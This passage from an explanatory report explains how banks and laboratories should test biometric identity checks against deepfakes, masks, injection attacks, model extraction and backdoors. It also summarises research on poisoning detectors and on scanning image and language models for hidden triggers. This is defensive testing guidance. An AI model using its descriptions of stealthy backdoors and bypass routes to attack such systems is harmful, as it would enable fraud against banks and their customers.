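Crude poisoning of the training data makes a model worse at everything, and ordinary accuracy tests usually reveal it. A backdoor is harder to find because the model behaves normally until its input contains a trigger the attacker chose. Vassilev and colleagues describe researchers who used sunglasses and earrings as triggers for face recognition. *From Detection to Correction* (2025) illustrates another attack triggered by subtle makeup, and notes that many developers train models on third-party cloud services.

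Iwamatsu, Ito and Aoki (2025), in *Backdoor Poisoning Attack Against Face Spoofing Attack Detection Methods*, planted a backdoor in software meant to stop presentation attacks. They chose one image of a face on a screen as the trigger. They used a neural network to hide features of that image in photos of live faces, with almost no visible change, and swapped these photos into the training data. With 60% poisoned data, one detector accepted the trigger image every time. Its average error rate on ordinary tests was 1.98%, compared with 2.56% for a clean version, so a laboratory that measured only the usual error rates would have passed the poisoned model.

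In the successful trials, at least half of the data was poisoned. That is far more than a stranger could slip into a well-run dataset, but a data vendor or a contractor who trains the model could do it. The attack was less reliable in other tests. On a different dataset, poisoning 80% of the data gave a success rate of only 43%. With another detector, the average error rate rose from 12.68% to 19.06%, which an alert developer might notice.

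Known real-world cases of poisoning have mostly involved systems that learn from their users. Vassilev and colleagues mention Microsoft's chatbot Tay, which the company took down within a day in 2016, and attempts to corrupt Gmail's spam filter with millions of emails. A supplier that retrains its face check on customers' selfies should therefore explain how it keeps attackers' selfies out of the training data.

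Provenance checks are the most basic defence. The supplier records where each dataset and ready-made model came from, who labelled the data and who could change it, and stores digital fingerprints of the files to detect later changes. These records don't help if the data was already poisoned when it arrived. Software can also search the data for unusual samples, but this works best when the attacker has poisoned a large share of the data, and it misses stealthier attacks.

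### Searching a finished model for triggers

A buyer or laboratory can also examine the finished model. *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence* (Reese, Kulp-McDowall and colleagues, 2026), the final report of a US intelligence research programme, compares two main approaches. Weight analysis looks for statistical oddities in the model's parameters. It is fast, but it works best on smaller models and with reference models for comparison. In trigger inversion, software works backwards from the model's behaviour to search for a small pattern that pushes many different inputs towards the same answer, and treats the model as suspect if it finds one.

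The programme scored detectors by AUC, the probability that a detector gives a randomly chosen backdoored model a higher suspicion score than a randomly chosen clean one. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect ranking gives 1. In a round on image classifiers in February 2021, three teams using trigger inversion scored 0.61, 0.90 and 0.93. A supplier who says only that it "scanned the model for backdoors" could have used any of these tools, including the one that did little better than guessing.

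One team built a scanner for language models. It tries each word or word fragment as the start of a hidden message and checks whether the rest follows with suspiciously high probability. The scanner reached an average AUC of 0.98 on 125 models, while older methods averaged 0.61. All the backdoors tested produced fixed phrases. Reese and colleagues consider triggers based on abstract concepts or the course of a conversation an unsolved problem. The programme didn't cover speech models, so suppliers of voice recognition can't use it as evidence that these tools work on their products.

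Attackers can make a backdoor harder to detect by letting it work only some of the time. Someone who can try a login many times may accept a trigger that works one time in five. In the language-model round, the four best detectors all scored perfectly on backdoors that worked in more than 95% of cases. When the programme's evaluators tried them on 12 models with less reliable backdoors, the worst result was close to guessing. In an earlier round on question answering, however, the same kind of change lowered most detectors' scores by less than 0.05.

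A search for backdoors can flag a clean model, because models sometimes learn shortcuts from their data that act like backdoors. For example, a model may rely on the grass in a photo to recognise a cow. An attacker can exploit such a shortcut even though nobody planted it, so a supplier that finds a working trigger should report a vulnerability whether or not it can prove sabotage. It should not promise that retraining has removed the problem, because no current method guarantees complete removal.

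A useful report entry might read: "Tool T, version 2, searched the model file with this fingerprint for trigger patches covering up to 5% of the image and found none. We did not search for makeup or lighting triggers. Half of the training images came from a vendor whose collection process we have not inspected." An entry like this is much easier to check than a claim of "no backdoors", though much less reassuring.

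### Copying the model or the stored faces

In model extraction, an attacker sends many inputs to a service and trains a substitute model on the outputs. An exact copy is generally infeasible, according to Vassilev and colleagues, but the attacker only needs a model that behaves similarly. The copy may be valuable in itself. It also lets the attacker compute adversarial examples in private and then try them on the real service, where they often still work.

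A laboratory can test for this with an extraction trial. The testers get the same access as a customer and a fixed number of queries, train a substitute model, and measure how often it agrees with the original on inputs not used to train either model. They should then try attacks calculated on the substitute against the original, because even a mediocre substitute may produce attacks that work. The report should give the number of queries and accounts, what the service returned for each query, the rate of agreement and the success rate of the transferred attacks.

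A failed trial shows only that one method didn't work within one budget. Attackers may spread their queries over many accounts, or avoid queries by measuring the electromagnetic signals from a device as it runs the model. If a supplier ships its model inside a phone app, attackers can try to read the model file directly. Query limits help, but Vassilev and colleagues warn that determined and well-funded attackers can get around them.

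Biometric systems also store templates, the numerical references created at enrolment. An attacker who steals a template may try to reconstruct a face image from it that passes the check. Testers can imitate this attack by reconstructing faces from volunteers' templates and presenting them to the system. As with model extraction, another reconstruction method may work even if the one tested fails, so the report should state the method used and the number of templates tried.

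Some suppliers may answer questions about extraction by citing differential privacy, a mathematical technique that limits what anyone can learn from a model about a single training record. It protects against attempts to reconstruct training data or to find out whether a particular person's data was used, but it does not guarantee protection against copying the model.

### Tested, argued not to apply, or untested

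A report should mark every attack family with one of three labels: tested, argued not to apply, or untested. If a report omits a family, readers can't tell whether it was ruled out for good reason, forgotten, or dropped because of an unwelcome result. Suppliers who admit to gaps may look worse than competitors who don't mention theirs, so buyers should require every supplier to cover the same list of attack families.

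The label "tested" needs a defined scope. If the laboratory tried injection attacks on Android phones but not on iPhones, that attack family should have two rows with different labels. Otherwise, a single trial on one old phone could get the same label as a month of testing.

A claim that an attack doesn't apply needs a reason that someone else can check. For example, a face check without a language model isn't open to prompt injection, but that changes if the bank later adds an assistant that reads uploaded documents. "Nobody has ever attacked us this way" isn't enough, because it is about how likely the attack is, not whether it is possible. If that is the only reason, the report should label the attack "untested" and list it among the residual risks that the bank knowingly accepts.

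### Completing the bank's claim

The bank can now define "deepfake" in the phrase "resistant to deepfakes". In its guide, Persona (2026) uses the word for AI-made images, audio or video of a real person, and tends to class wholly invented faces separately. Others call both deepfakes. Singal (2026) reports in *Beyond ‘deepfake’* that Persona and researchers at the University at Buffalo launched a taxonomy in September to give the industry a common language for selfie fraud. The bank follows Persona's narrower usage.

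A test report also has to say how the deepfake reaches the system. Carta separates the injection method, such as a virtual camera, from the material injected, such as a face swap. An attacker can instead show the camera the same face swap on a second screen, but good detectors now recognise screens easily, so injection is more promising.

A claim about deepfakes would leave out most of the fraud, even if it were well tested. Persona analysed over 27 million fraudulent selfies for its report on the first half of 2026 and found AI-generated content in nearly one in four. Most attempts were fairly simple presentation attacks, and fraudsters who used injection were more likely to inject videos of real people than AI selfies. These figures come from one supplier and cover only the fraud it recognised, but they are reason enough for the bank to list stolen genuine videos in its table.

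With imaginary names and numbers, the complete claim could read:

> From 5 to 30 October 2026, Laboratory L tried to open accounts in the names of 20 consenting people. It attacked app version 4.2 on three Android phones and three iPhones (models listed), with server version 7.1 and the thresholds used for customers. The testers used face swaps and videos that make the victim's face copy the attacker's movements, all based on photos of social-media quality. They knew how the attack detection works, but did not have the models' parameters and saw only "accepted" or "rejected". They used two routes: showing the deepfake on a second screen and injecting it on the Android phones. For each route, they had ten working days and €5,000. Each application allowed three attempts. Before the test, the bank set a limit of 1% for each route. The system accepted 1 of 600 applications with a deepfake on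 a second screen and 9 of 400 with an injected deepfake. It rejected 14 of 1,000 honest applications. Staff reviewed none of the applications.

The coverage table goes with it:

| Attack | Status | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Deepfake of a real person on a screen | Tested | 1 of 600 applications accepted |
| Deepfake injected on Android | Tested | 9 of 400 applications accepted |
| Deepfake injected on iPhone | Untested | Planned for the next version |
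| Stolen genuine video, injected | Untested | Could use the same route as the deepfakes |
| Prints and masks | Untested | An older certificate covers app version 4.0 only |
| Invented face with a forged passport | Untested | Needs a joint test with the document check |
| Morphed passport photo | Untested | The bank relies on the passport office |
| Digital adversarial example | Untested | Could use the same route as injected deepfakes |
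| Physical adversarial example | Untested | No trials with printed glasses or makeup |
| Poisoning or backdoor | Untested | The supplier has listed its datasets, but nobody has searched for triggers |
| Model extraction | Untested | The app limits each account to three attempts, but nobody has tried with many accounts |
| Template extraction | Argued not to apply | Bank and supplier delete selfies and templates after each check; review if the bank adds face login |
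| Prompt injection | Argued not to apply | No language model reads customers' input; review if that changes |
| Break-in at the other seven points | Tested | Separate penetration test of the same versions, September 2026 |

Deepfakes shown on a screen succeeded at a rate within the bank's limit, but injected ones succeeded in 2.25% of applications, more than twice the limit. By its own standard, the bank therefore can't advertise the check as "resistant to deepfakes". It would be better to strengthen the app's defences against injection and repeat the test than to limit the claim to deepfakes shown on a screen, because a fraudster who can alter the app has no reason to use a screen.

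## Testing attacks shown to a biometric sensor

The bank's coverage table lists prints and masks as untested because its only certificate covers an older version of the app. To fill that gap, the bank needs a presentation attack test, in which laboratory staff hold photos, screens and masks up to the camera and count how many the software accepts. Laboratories usually follow ISO/IEC 30107-3, whose current edition dates from January 2023. The standard defines terms, error rates and testing principles, but whoever plans the test chooses the attacks.

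### Choosing species, items and people

Testers need several items of each attack species, because production varies and some faces are easier to copy than others. According to ISO (2023), the uncertainty of an error rate depends on the number of items and people, so 150 presentations of a single mask are weaker evidence than ten presentations of each of 15 masks of different people.

No selection of species is complete. The material, thickness, age, moisture and mixing ratio of a fake fingerprint can all affect the result. ISO estimates that known materials alone allow tens of thousands of species. Testing them properly would take hundreds of thousands of presentations, and the error rates still wouldn't apply to new materials.

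Testers can at least make good examples of the species they choose. ISO considers it reasonable to assume that attackers always achieve the best possible quality, which gives a minimum detection rate for the chosen attacks and reduces the number of trials needed. Testers first try out variants and keep the most effective ones. The report should leave these practice runs out of the results, because counting dozens of failed early attempts would make the detector look better than it is.

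The laboratory also needs to test honest users. ISO counts every good-faith presentation as bona fide, including those by people with little training or skill. If the staff coach volunteers until the app works smoothly, the app will reject a smaller share of them than of the bank's honest customers.

### Presenting the attacks and counting the errors

iBeta's *Identy Fingerprint PAD Level 1 Confirmation Letter* (2026) describes a typical procedure. The testers made one honest presentation, then three attacks, and repeated this until they had 150 attacks and 50 honest presentations for the species or had used up eight hours. Mixing the two is useful because a crashed server also stops every attack, and the next honest presentation would expose it.

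Testers must agree beforehand on what counts as a successful attack. In the Identy test, the message "Verification Failed" counted as a success for the attacker, apparently because the fake finger had passed the liveness check and failed only at a later stage. A request to retake the picture counted as a failure. A reader without the letter's list of messages could easily assume the opposite.

Sometimes the system doesn't respond at all, for example because it doesn't recognise a mask as a face. ISO has separate non-response rates for attacks and for honest presentations. Including non-responses in the denominator can change the main result. If testers present a mask 150 times, the system ignores it 30 times and the detector accepts it six times, the miss rate is 4% of all presentations but 5% of those that got a response. A report should give all three counts.

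The two basic error rates of a detector are:

APCER for species s = attacks of species s that the detector takes for honest use ÷ all attacks of species s

BPCER = honest presentations that the detector takes for attacks ÷ all honest presentations

### The worst species and the pooled average

Suppose the testers present six species 50 times each. The detector makes no errors on five of them but accepts ten presentations of the sixth. The pooled error rate is 10 out of 300, or 3.3%, while the rate for the sixth species is 20%. An attacker who learns of the sixth species will stop using the others, so the 20% rate is the one that matters for security. Adding five more species that never succeed would lower the pooled rate to 1.8% without any change to the product.

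For this reason, ISO requires evaluators to rate species separately. It also defines the rate for a given attack potential as the highest APCER among the species at that level of effort. ISO's example compares two systems on ten species. One detects 90% of attacks but misses every presentation of the tenth species, while the other detects 85% of each. The first is less secure despite its better average, unless something prevents attackers from using the tenth species.

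Even the rate for the worst species doesn't predict how often real attacks will succeed, because fifty presentations leave a wide margin of error and a more experienced tester might succeed more often with the same mask. ISO warns that different laboratories won't necessarily reproduce each other's error rates.

### Two thresholds in NIST's comparison

Both error rates depend on the threshold for the detector's alarm. If a higher score means a more suspicious image, then at threshold T:

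APCER(T) = share of attack images that score below T

BPCER(T) = share of honest images that score T or higher

Raising T therefore rejects fewer honest users and misses more attacks. Ngan, Grother and Hom (2023), in *Face Analysis Technology Evaluation (FATE) Part 10*, measured this trade-off for 82 algorithms from 45 developers. They ran the software on about 20,000 attack images in nine categories and 21,000 honest images. Developers submitted their algorithms in January and February 2023, so the results are now mainly of historical interest, but few public tests show the effect of the threshold so clearly.

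The table shows the results of one of the stronger algorithms, from the supplier ID R&D, against impersonation attacks. NIST named only the attack types that several developers detected well, and kept the others secret.

| Attack type | Attacks missed when the detector flags 1% of honest images | Honest images flagged when the detector misses 1% of attacks |
|---|---|---|
| Print or screen, edges and hands visible | 0% | 0.01% |
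| Print or screen, zoomed in | 0.5% | 0.6% |
| Flexible silicone mask | 2% | 1.2% |
| Undisclosed type 1 | 10% | 8.2% |
| Undisclosed type 4 | 42% | 39.5% |
| Undisclosed type 7 | 42% | 35.6% |

A supplier that tested only prints, screens and silicone masks could truthfully report that this algorithm misses at most 2% of attacks while flagging 1% of genuine images. At the same threshold, it missed 42% of attacks of two other types. To reduce the miss rate to 1% for every attack type in the table, the operator would have to flag about 40% of genuine images, which is too many for any bank to accept.

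The ranking of products also depends on the threshold. On undisclosed attack type 1, an iProov algorithm ranked first when at most 1% of attacks could be missed, flagging only 6.9% of honest images. When at most 1% of honest images could be flagged, it wasn't among the ten best, which means it missed at least 47% of the attacks. The claim "ranked first by NIST" can therefore badly mislead anyone using a different threshold.

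Small changes in how an attacker presents an item can affect detection as much as the item itself. Ngan and colleagues tested each photo of a print or screen twice, the second time zoomed in so that the edges and the attacker's hands were out of view. One algorithm from Alice Biometrics missed none of the original photos but at least 6% of the zoomed ones. It may have relied partly on the hands and edges, which an attacker can keep out of view.

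Detection also depends on whether the attacker wants to impersonate someone or avoid recognition. NIST tested evasion separately, with 27 of the algorithms. With the threshold set to flag 1% of images containing no attack, the lowest miss rate on undisclosed attack type 4 was 13% for impersonation and 62% for evasion. An impersonation test for account fraud is therefore a poor guide to how well an algorithm detects people evading a watchlist.

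Ngan and colleagues counted an algorithm's failure to process an image as an alarm. This lowers the rate of missed attacks, but refusing a genuine image counts as a false alarm, so an algorithm couldn't gain much by refusing difficult pictures. The test covered only software that examines a finished image or video. It left out infrared cameras, instructions to turn the head, and injected images, so many phone-based products could perform better or worse in practice.

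### The detector alone and the full system

In a test of the detector alone, a mask succeeds if the software takes it for a live person. In a full-system test, the mask must also match the victim's reference. The result is the impostor attack presentation accept rate:

IAPAR for species s = impostor attacks of species s that the system accepts as the victim ÷ all impostor attacks of species s

iBeta's *Nubarium PAD Level 2 Confirmation Letter* (2026) covers a full-system test of a face-recognition app from the supplier Nubarium. Six people enrolled and logged in five times each. The testers then attacked each person's account ten times with each of five species, making 300 attempts, and none succeeded. Finally, the six people logged in again, to show that the system still recognised them. By contrast, iBeta's *Iris ID PAD Level 2 Confirmation Letter* (2026) describes a test of the detector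 alone, with 150 attacks per species instead of 60. Both letters say "Level 2", so a buyer has to read the method to notice the difference.

A full-system result of 0% doesn't show whether the detector recognised the masks or the comparison software rejected them as a poor likeness. In the second case, a better mask might succeed. Nubarium's app responded differently to the two kinds of failure, so the testers could have counted them separately, but the letter gives only the total. Testing the detector alone can exaggerate the danger, because some of the masks it accepts would fail the comparison. A supplier with a complete product should report both the full-system and detector-only rates.

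The 2023 edition of the standard added a measure that combines security with convenience, the relative impostor attack presentation accept rate:

RIAPAR = IAPAR + FRR, at one fixed threshold

FRR, the false rejection rate, is the share of honest users whom the whole system turns away, whether the detector or the comparison software is at fault. ID R&D gives a worked example with 10,000 honest samples and 1,000 impostor attacks:

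1. The detector rejects 420 honest samples, so BPCER is 4.2%. It accepts four attacks, so APCER is 0.4%.
2. The comparison software rejects five of the remaining 9,580 honest samples. In total, the system rejects 425 of 10,000, so FRR is 4.25%.
3. Three of the four remaining attacks match their victims, so IAPAR is 0.3%.
4. RIAPAR is 0.3% + 4.25% = 4.55%.

Nearly all of the total comes from honest users whom the detector rejected. According to ID R&D, the measure is meant to count these rejections so that an overly strict detector can no longer get a perfect score. The argument is sound, though the company has an interest in the change because it sells a detector that it advertises for its low rate of false alarms.

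Two systems can have the same sum even though a bank would hardly consider them equal. A system that accepts 4% of attacks and rejects 1% of customers gets 5%, as does one that accepts no attacks and rejects 5% of customers. The report therefore needs both rates as well as the sum. Although ID R&D describes RIAPAR as mandatory, iBeta's letter on Nubarium doesn't mention it and leaves the rate of honest users rejected to the final report, so buyers should ask for that report.

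### Where "Level 1, 2 and 3" come from

Paravision's *Making sense of DHS RIVR PAD in a world of iBeta*, an article by another supplier of face recognition, points out that ISO's standard sets no pass mark and no numbered levels of difficulty. iBeta set the levels and limits that suppliers advertise. Confusion about this is understandable, because iBeta's *PAD Testing* (2022), a short guide for customers, attributed two levels to the standard.

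| | Level 1 | Level 2 | Level 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attack items | Simple, from readily available materials | Mid-level, such as latex or resin masks, up to $300 per species | High-level, such as custom hyper-realistic masks |
| Time limit per species | 8 hours | 24 hours | 56 hours |
| Species | Six in the Identy test | Five | Three in the Incode test |
| Presentations per species and device, detector alone | 150 attacks, 50 honest | 150 attacks, 50 honest | 150 attacks, 50 honest |

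Biometric Update's *RealSense, Unikrew, Pixel confirmed to iBeta biometric PAD Level 2* gives the price limit and the number of species for Level 2, and iBeta's *Incode PAD Level 3 Confirmation Letter* (2026) gives the Level 3 figures. Higher levels allow more time for the same number of presentations. If the testers use all the time allowed, they average 2.4 minutes per presentation at Level 1 and about 17 minutes at Level 3. They spend some of the extra time on the surroundings. In Biometric Update's *iBeta's biometric presentation attack detection testing levels up*, a sponsored article, the laboratory's staff describe adjusting the lighting to the system under attack and hiring artists to make items that imitate the movements some detectors require.

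According to Paravision, iBeta's pass limit for missed attacks is 0%, and its limit for rejecting honest users is often 15%. A product that turns away about one honest person in seven could therefore pass, and the public letter wouldn't show that rejection rate.

The letters also don't record failed attempts to pass. According to the sponsored article, a supplier may retry twice after failing the readiness review and once after failing the test itself. Retesting a repaired product is reasonable, but a supplier that fixes the weakness the testers found and then faces the same attacks has had practice against them. A report should give the number of rounds and describe what changed between them.

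Other laboratories use the same labels for different tests. Biometric Update's *Paravision biometric liveness detection reaches PAD Level 3 in Ingenium evaluation* describes a Level 3 test in which the laboratory Ingenium made 1,900 attempts with 190 attack items from three levels of sophistication. This test had more attempts than Incode's 900-attack test at iBeta but included simpler attacks, so one Level 3 result cannot substitute for the other.

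The FIDO Alliance's certification has two main levels of attack testing, and iBeta notes that each also includes tests of ordinary recognition performance, unlike a test under ISO's standard. The FIDO Alliance's *Biometrics Requirements* (2024) use IAPAR, which measures the full system. An appendix sorts attack species for fingerprint, face, iris and voice by attack potential, and other clauses set rules for describing the product, logging the test and protecting participants' privacy. A bank can therefore learn more from a FIDO certificate than from a letter on the detector alone, provided that it uses the system in the certified configuration.

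### The US government's tests of remote identity checks

The Department of Homeland Security (DHS) compares products using its own thresholds. Biometric Update's *Idemia liveness detection tops DHS evaluation* reports that some products, including Idemia's, detected every attack in an earlier round, the Remote Identity Validation Technology Demonstration. It also reports that the rejection of honest users needed to be reduced.

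The results of the next round, the Remote Identity Validation Rally (RIVR), came out in March 2026. DHS tested six active and 12 passive systems. It ran the passive systems on stored samples and had real users try the active ones from start to finish, which let it also measure how long the active systems took and how satisfied users were. The attacks fell into three classes, from simple attacks (Class A) to those that require special equipment and considerable resources (Class C).

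Biometric Update's *RIVR results show biometric liveness detection effectiveness highly variable* reports that eight of the 12 passive systems met at least the threshold for rejected honest users, but only one met the threshold for missed attacks. Of the six active systems, three met at least the threshold for missed attacks, and two met at least the threshold for rejected honest users. The table shows three of the best results.

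| System | Type | Attacks missed | Honest presentations rejected | Average time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Paravision | Passive | 1.7% | Under 0.5% | 2.3 seconds, software only |
| Idemia | Active | 3.3% | 4.8% | 23 seconds, whole transaction |
| Identy | Active | 0% | 3.4% on Android, about 6% on iOS | Under 20 seconds, whole transaction |

*Identy.io achieves zero attack acceptance in DHS RIVR face liveness evaluation* (2026), the company's announcement, reports Identy's figures by phone type. The limit for rejecting honest users was 5%, which the system met on Android but missed on iOS. An average of the two would be of little use to a bank whose customers mostly use iPhones.

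Identy and Paravision had each previously scored 0% on both error rates at iBeta's Level 2. In the government's test, Paravision's system missed some attacks and Identy's rejected some honest users. The attacks and the people differed between the tests, and the system versions may have too, but a buyer could not have relied on the earlier scores to predict the government's results.

DHS publishes the results under aliases, and each supplier decides whether to reveal its own. The public therefore hears mostly from suppliers that are pleased with their results, and even they can report them selectively. Biometric Update's *Aware active and passive liveness tested in RIVR's biometric PAD track* reports that Aware's active system blocked all Class A and B attacks, and its passive system all Class C attacks. These results leave out how the active system did in Class C and how the passive system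 did in Classes A and B. Paravision, one of the winners, sensibly advises buyers to ask every supplier whether it took part and under which alias.

Kimery reported in September that DHS is adding deepfakes and AI-generated identity documents to its tests (*DHS expands RIVR testing to deepfakes, AI-generated IDs*, 2026). The March results therefore don't support claims about either, or about injection, which needs its own test.

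### Voice

The same error rates apply to voice recognition. The attacker plays a recording or a synthetic voice to the microphone. A species might consist of all voices cloned with one speech generator and played through one type of loudspeaker. The report should state the type of loudspeaker, its distance from the microphone and the background noise, since each can change the sound the detector receives.

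The best-known public comparison is ASVspoof, a series of academic challenges for detecting fake speech. The fifth, ASVspoof 5, ran in 2024 with two tracks, one for detectors alone and one for detectors combined with speaker recognition. The organisers used different speech generators for the training and test data, so entrants faced unfamiliar attacks. They also included adversarial attacks for the first time, meaning fake speech that an algorithm had altered to mislead the detector.

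ASVspoof 5 supplied its fake speech as audio files, without playing it to a microphone. Earlier editions had a separate task for replayed recordings, but this one didn't. A good ASVspoof 5 score is therefore evidence that a detector recognises synthetic speech, but not that a bank's app will detect speech played from a loudspeaker in front of the phone. For a telephone line, the bank should also test with real calls, because the network compresses the voice and may remove the traces the detector relies on. As with faces, the supplier should give the error rate for each speech generator as well as the overall score.

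### What the test report must contain

The core of the report is a table with one row per species. With invented figures, the one for the bank's app could look like this:

| Species | Items | Attacks | No response | Passed the detector | Accepted as the victim |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inkjet print | 20 | 200 | 4 | 0 | 0 |
| Photo on a tablet | 20 | 200 | 0 | 2 | 2 |
| Paper mask | 20 | 200 | 11 | 1 | 0 |
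| Silicone mask | 5 | 200 | 0 | 12 | 7 |

The silicone mask is the worst species, with an APCER of 6% and an IAPAR of 3.5%. Pooling all the species would give rates of only 1.9% and 1.1%. Suppose the laboratory also recorded 1,000 honest presentations, of which six got no response, the detector rejected 21 and the comparison software rejected five. BPCER is then 2.1%, FRR is 3.2% because it counts all 32 failures, and RIAPAR is 3.2% + 3.5% = 6.7%.

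To interpret these figures, the reader also needs:

- the exact target of evaluation, including both thresholds;
- whether the laboratory tested the detector alone or the full system, and whether the attackers wanted to impersonate someone or avoid recognition;
- how the testers made each species, in general terms, with the cost, time and skill it took;
- how many people the testers copied, how good their source photos were, and how many people presented the items;
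- who the honest users were, how much help they got, and their results by phone type and demographic group;
- the number of attempts per transaction, the messages that counted as success, and the treatment of non-responses;
- the time limit per species, and whether the testers reached the planned number of presentations;
- any earlier rounds that the product failed, and what the supplier changed afterwards;
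- the name of the laboratory, who paid it, who chose the species, and whose pass limits it applied.

A buyer can check some of this independently in iBeta's searchable list of confirmation letters. Each letter is valid only for the version tested. Some clients choose not to publish their letters, so a product missing from the list hasn't necessarily failed.

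## Testing attacks that replace the captured data

In a presentation test, the camera films the fake, and the detector can look for signs such as the edges of a print or the glow of a screen. An injection attack bypasses the camera, so no print or screen appears in the picture. Carta, who edited the European specification for injection tests, adds that an injected fake loses little or no image quality.

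A stolen recording can be even harder to detect. Suppose a fraudster obtains a video that a bank's customer once made for another company's identity check. The video shows the real customer, and its only flaw is that it was recorded earlier, so a detector trained on masks and screens has nothing to flag. A product can therefore get a perfect score in a presentation test and still accept this video.

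Two documents describe how to test for such attacks. The European specification is CEN's *Biometric data injection attack detection* (2024), usually known as CEN/TS 18099. ISO and the IEC, its counterpart for electrical technology, are developing an international standard, ISO/IEC 25456, which builds on the European text. Its first working draft is *Information technology — Biometrics — Biometric data injection attack detection* (2025).

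### The way in and the data

Both documents distinguish the injection method from the injected data, which they call the injection instrument. In one group of methods, the attacker gives the service a false camera, such as software, a plug-in device or a program that imitates a whole phone. In the other, a real camera films as usual and the attacker replaces the data before it reaches the rest of the system.

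Both kinds of attack require some control over the device, which an attacker has when a selfie check runs on their own phone or laptop. An attacker usually has more freedom on a computer than on a phone, so a supplier's website may be easier to attack than its app.

| Instrument | Example | Most useful defence |
|---|---|---|
| Unmodified recording | Stolen video of the victim, or several clips joined together | An unpredictable instruction that the recording doesn't follow |
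| Forgery made in advance | Deepfake of the victim, finished before the session | Unpredictable instructions and a search for flaws |
| Live forgery | Face swap that follows the attacker's movements | A search for flaws in the picture |
| Fully artificial data | AI-generated face that hides the attacker's identity | A search for flaws in the picture |

In the draft, an attack type combines one method with one instrument species, so ten species and two methods can make 20 attack types. A report should show them in a grid, because a deepfake that fails through a virtual camera may succeed by another method.

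### Defences against each part

Some defences against injection methods check for a virtual camera, or for a phone whose owner has removed the manufacturer's restrictions. Others disguise the app's code to slow attackers down, or use cryptography to authenticate the camera and protect its data in transit.

This is difficult because much of it runs on a device the attacker owns. ISO/IEC concede that an app can't be sure its data comes from the real camera. Cameras could digitally sign their pictures, but experts at the European Association for Biometrics don't expect this to become mandatory soon, according to Biometric Update's *EAB previews biometric injection attack detection standardization developments*.

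Defences against instruments examine the data that arrives. The service may ask the user to turn their head, or change the camera's focus, and then check the data for the expected effect. These changes must be unpredictable. With two equally likely sequences, "right, then left" and "left, then right", a fraudster with one prepared video has a 50% chance of success. With 100, the chance is 1% per attempt, but almost 10% over ten attempts if each uses a new sequence. The draft requires the server to choose the sequence because an attacker could alter a choice made on the phone.

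Random instructions do little against a live face swap, because the attacker can follow them. But live forgeries tend to have more visible flaws, such as blurring around the mouth or eyes, than forgeries prepared in advance. Software can search for these flaws, and an instruction to move an object in front of the face may produce more of them, so instructions and flaw detection work best together.

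Defences against injection methods usually depend on cryptography, but neither document covers testing how well the supplier has implemented it. Encrypted or signed video therefore needs a separate assessment.

### Which edition applies

Buyers may see CEN/TS 18099 cited with the year 2024, 2025 or 2026, but these appear to be the same text. National standards bodies can give a European text their own year. iTeh Standards' *Biometric data injection attack detection* shows that Slovenia's 2025 version is identical to the European one from 2024. SIS's *Biometric data injection attack detection* (2026), the Swedish catalogue entry, lists a first edition with the same scope. Estonia's catalogue lists only CEN's 2024 text as valid. The first real change may come from a review that CEN scheduled for late 2026, two years after approval, when its members consider whether to make the specification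 a full European standard.

The international standard is taking longer than some participants had hoped. The original proposal, ISO/IEC's *Ballot text for NP 25456* (2024), gave July 2027 as the target publication date. Andrew Hughes of FaceTec, who sits on the committee, expected a stable draft by January 2026, according to Biometric Update's *ISO biometric injection attack detection standard on the way*. ISO/IEC's project page still lists a working draft whose comment period has closed, a stage reached on 6 June 2025. In Biometric Update's *iBeta launches Injection Attack Detection testing against CENS/TS 18099* (2026), a sponsored article from June, iBeta staff still expected publication in 2027 but said that many points were under discussion.

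The working draft differs little in substance from the proposal. It renamed the "identification" phase of an attack "discovery", because identification already means a one-to-many search in biometrics, and added examples of attacks on remote identity checks. The requirements for each level and the points for an attacker's time and expertise stayed the same. The committee is now discussing a minimum list of injection methods, which would make it harder for a laboratory to choose only easy ones. Singal reports an end-of-2026 deadline for trust service providers, so they can't wait for the committee to finish.

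### The security target

Before any attack, the laboratory needs a security target, the document that defines what the test is about. Under the draft, it has seven parts:

1. a synthesis that identifies the product;
2. a description of the product, its use, its typical users and anything it depends on;
3. the technical environment in which it operates;
4. the assets it protects;
5. the threats;
6. the security functions that are meant to stop them;
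7. the coverage, which shows which function deals with which threat.

For the bank's selfie check, an asset might be a customer's right not to have accounts opened in their name. One threat would be an injected face swap on Android, and the functions against it might be virtual-camera detection and requests for random head movements. If the coverage part lists no function against stolen genuine videos, everyone can see the gap before testing begins.

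The supplier can write the security target or help the laboratory write it, which gives the supplier some influence over the test. The draft limits this influence by having the laboratory select the attack types, whereas Idiap agreed the species with Mobai for its presentation test. The laboratory must also try some instruments and methods that the security target doesn't list, so a supplier can't rule out an attack by omitting it. The laboratory also has to confirm that the security target takes account of all existing threats, although in practice it can only check those it knows about.

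### How much testing each level requires

| | Basic | Substantial | High |
|---|---|---|---|
| Instrument species | None | At least 10 | At least 15 |
| Injection methods | None | At least 2 | At least 3 |
| Information about the product | Statement of conformity | Security target | At least the security target |
| Effort | Self-assessment, or 2–3 person-days at a laboratory | 25 person-days | At least 30 person-days |
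| Attacks the product must withstand | Up to 19 points | Up to 39 points | All practical attacks |

Under CEN/TS 18099, a product can reach the Basic level without being tested against any attacks. Either the developer confirms that the product meets a minimum set of technical requirements, or a laboratory does so in two or three days. A supplier that advertises "conformity with CEN/TS 18099" should therefore state which level its product reached.

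The person-days at the higher levels include writing the security target, making the instruments and writing the report. An evaluation at Substantial may leave only two or three weeks for the attacks. The minimum for High is five days longer, even though High requires five more species and another method, so the actual number of days is worth reporting.

A product can also pass without its deepfake detector being tested, which a buyer might not realise. The laboratory first has to get data into the system. If it can't make any injection method work in the available time, the draft doesn't require it to create any instruments. The product then passes because it blocked the injection, and the evaluation gives no evidence of how it would handle a deepfake if an attacker later found a way in. iBeta's staff accept this approach and don't mind which part of a system stops the attack. That is reasonable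 for a verdict on the whole product, but the test report should state for each injection method whether the testers got any data through.

### Honest users and the 15% ceiling

The laboratory must carry out at least 300 legitimate transactions. It then compares the share of honest users rejected with the supplier's figure in the security target. The draft recommends a maximum of 15%, or 45 rejections in 300 transactions. This is very lenient for a bank, so the supplier's figure matters more.

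In the draft, a test of the injection detector alone reports BPCER, and a test of the full system reports the false non-match rate. The formula for the false non-match rate appears to contain a copying error. As written, it counts only honest presentations that the system classifies as injection attacks and omits honest users whom the face comparison rejects. Until the committee corrects the formula, a report on a full system should state which rejections its rate includes.

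The report must give results for each volunteer as well as the total. If the system rejects 30 of 300 transactions, it may have failed many people once each or one person almost every time.

### Scoring a successful attack

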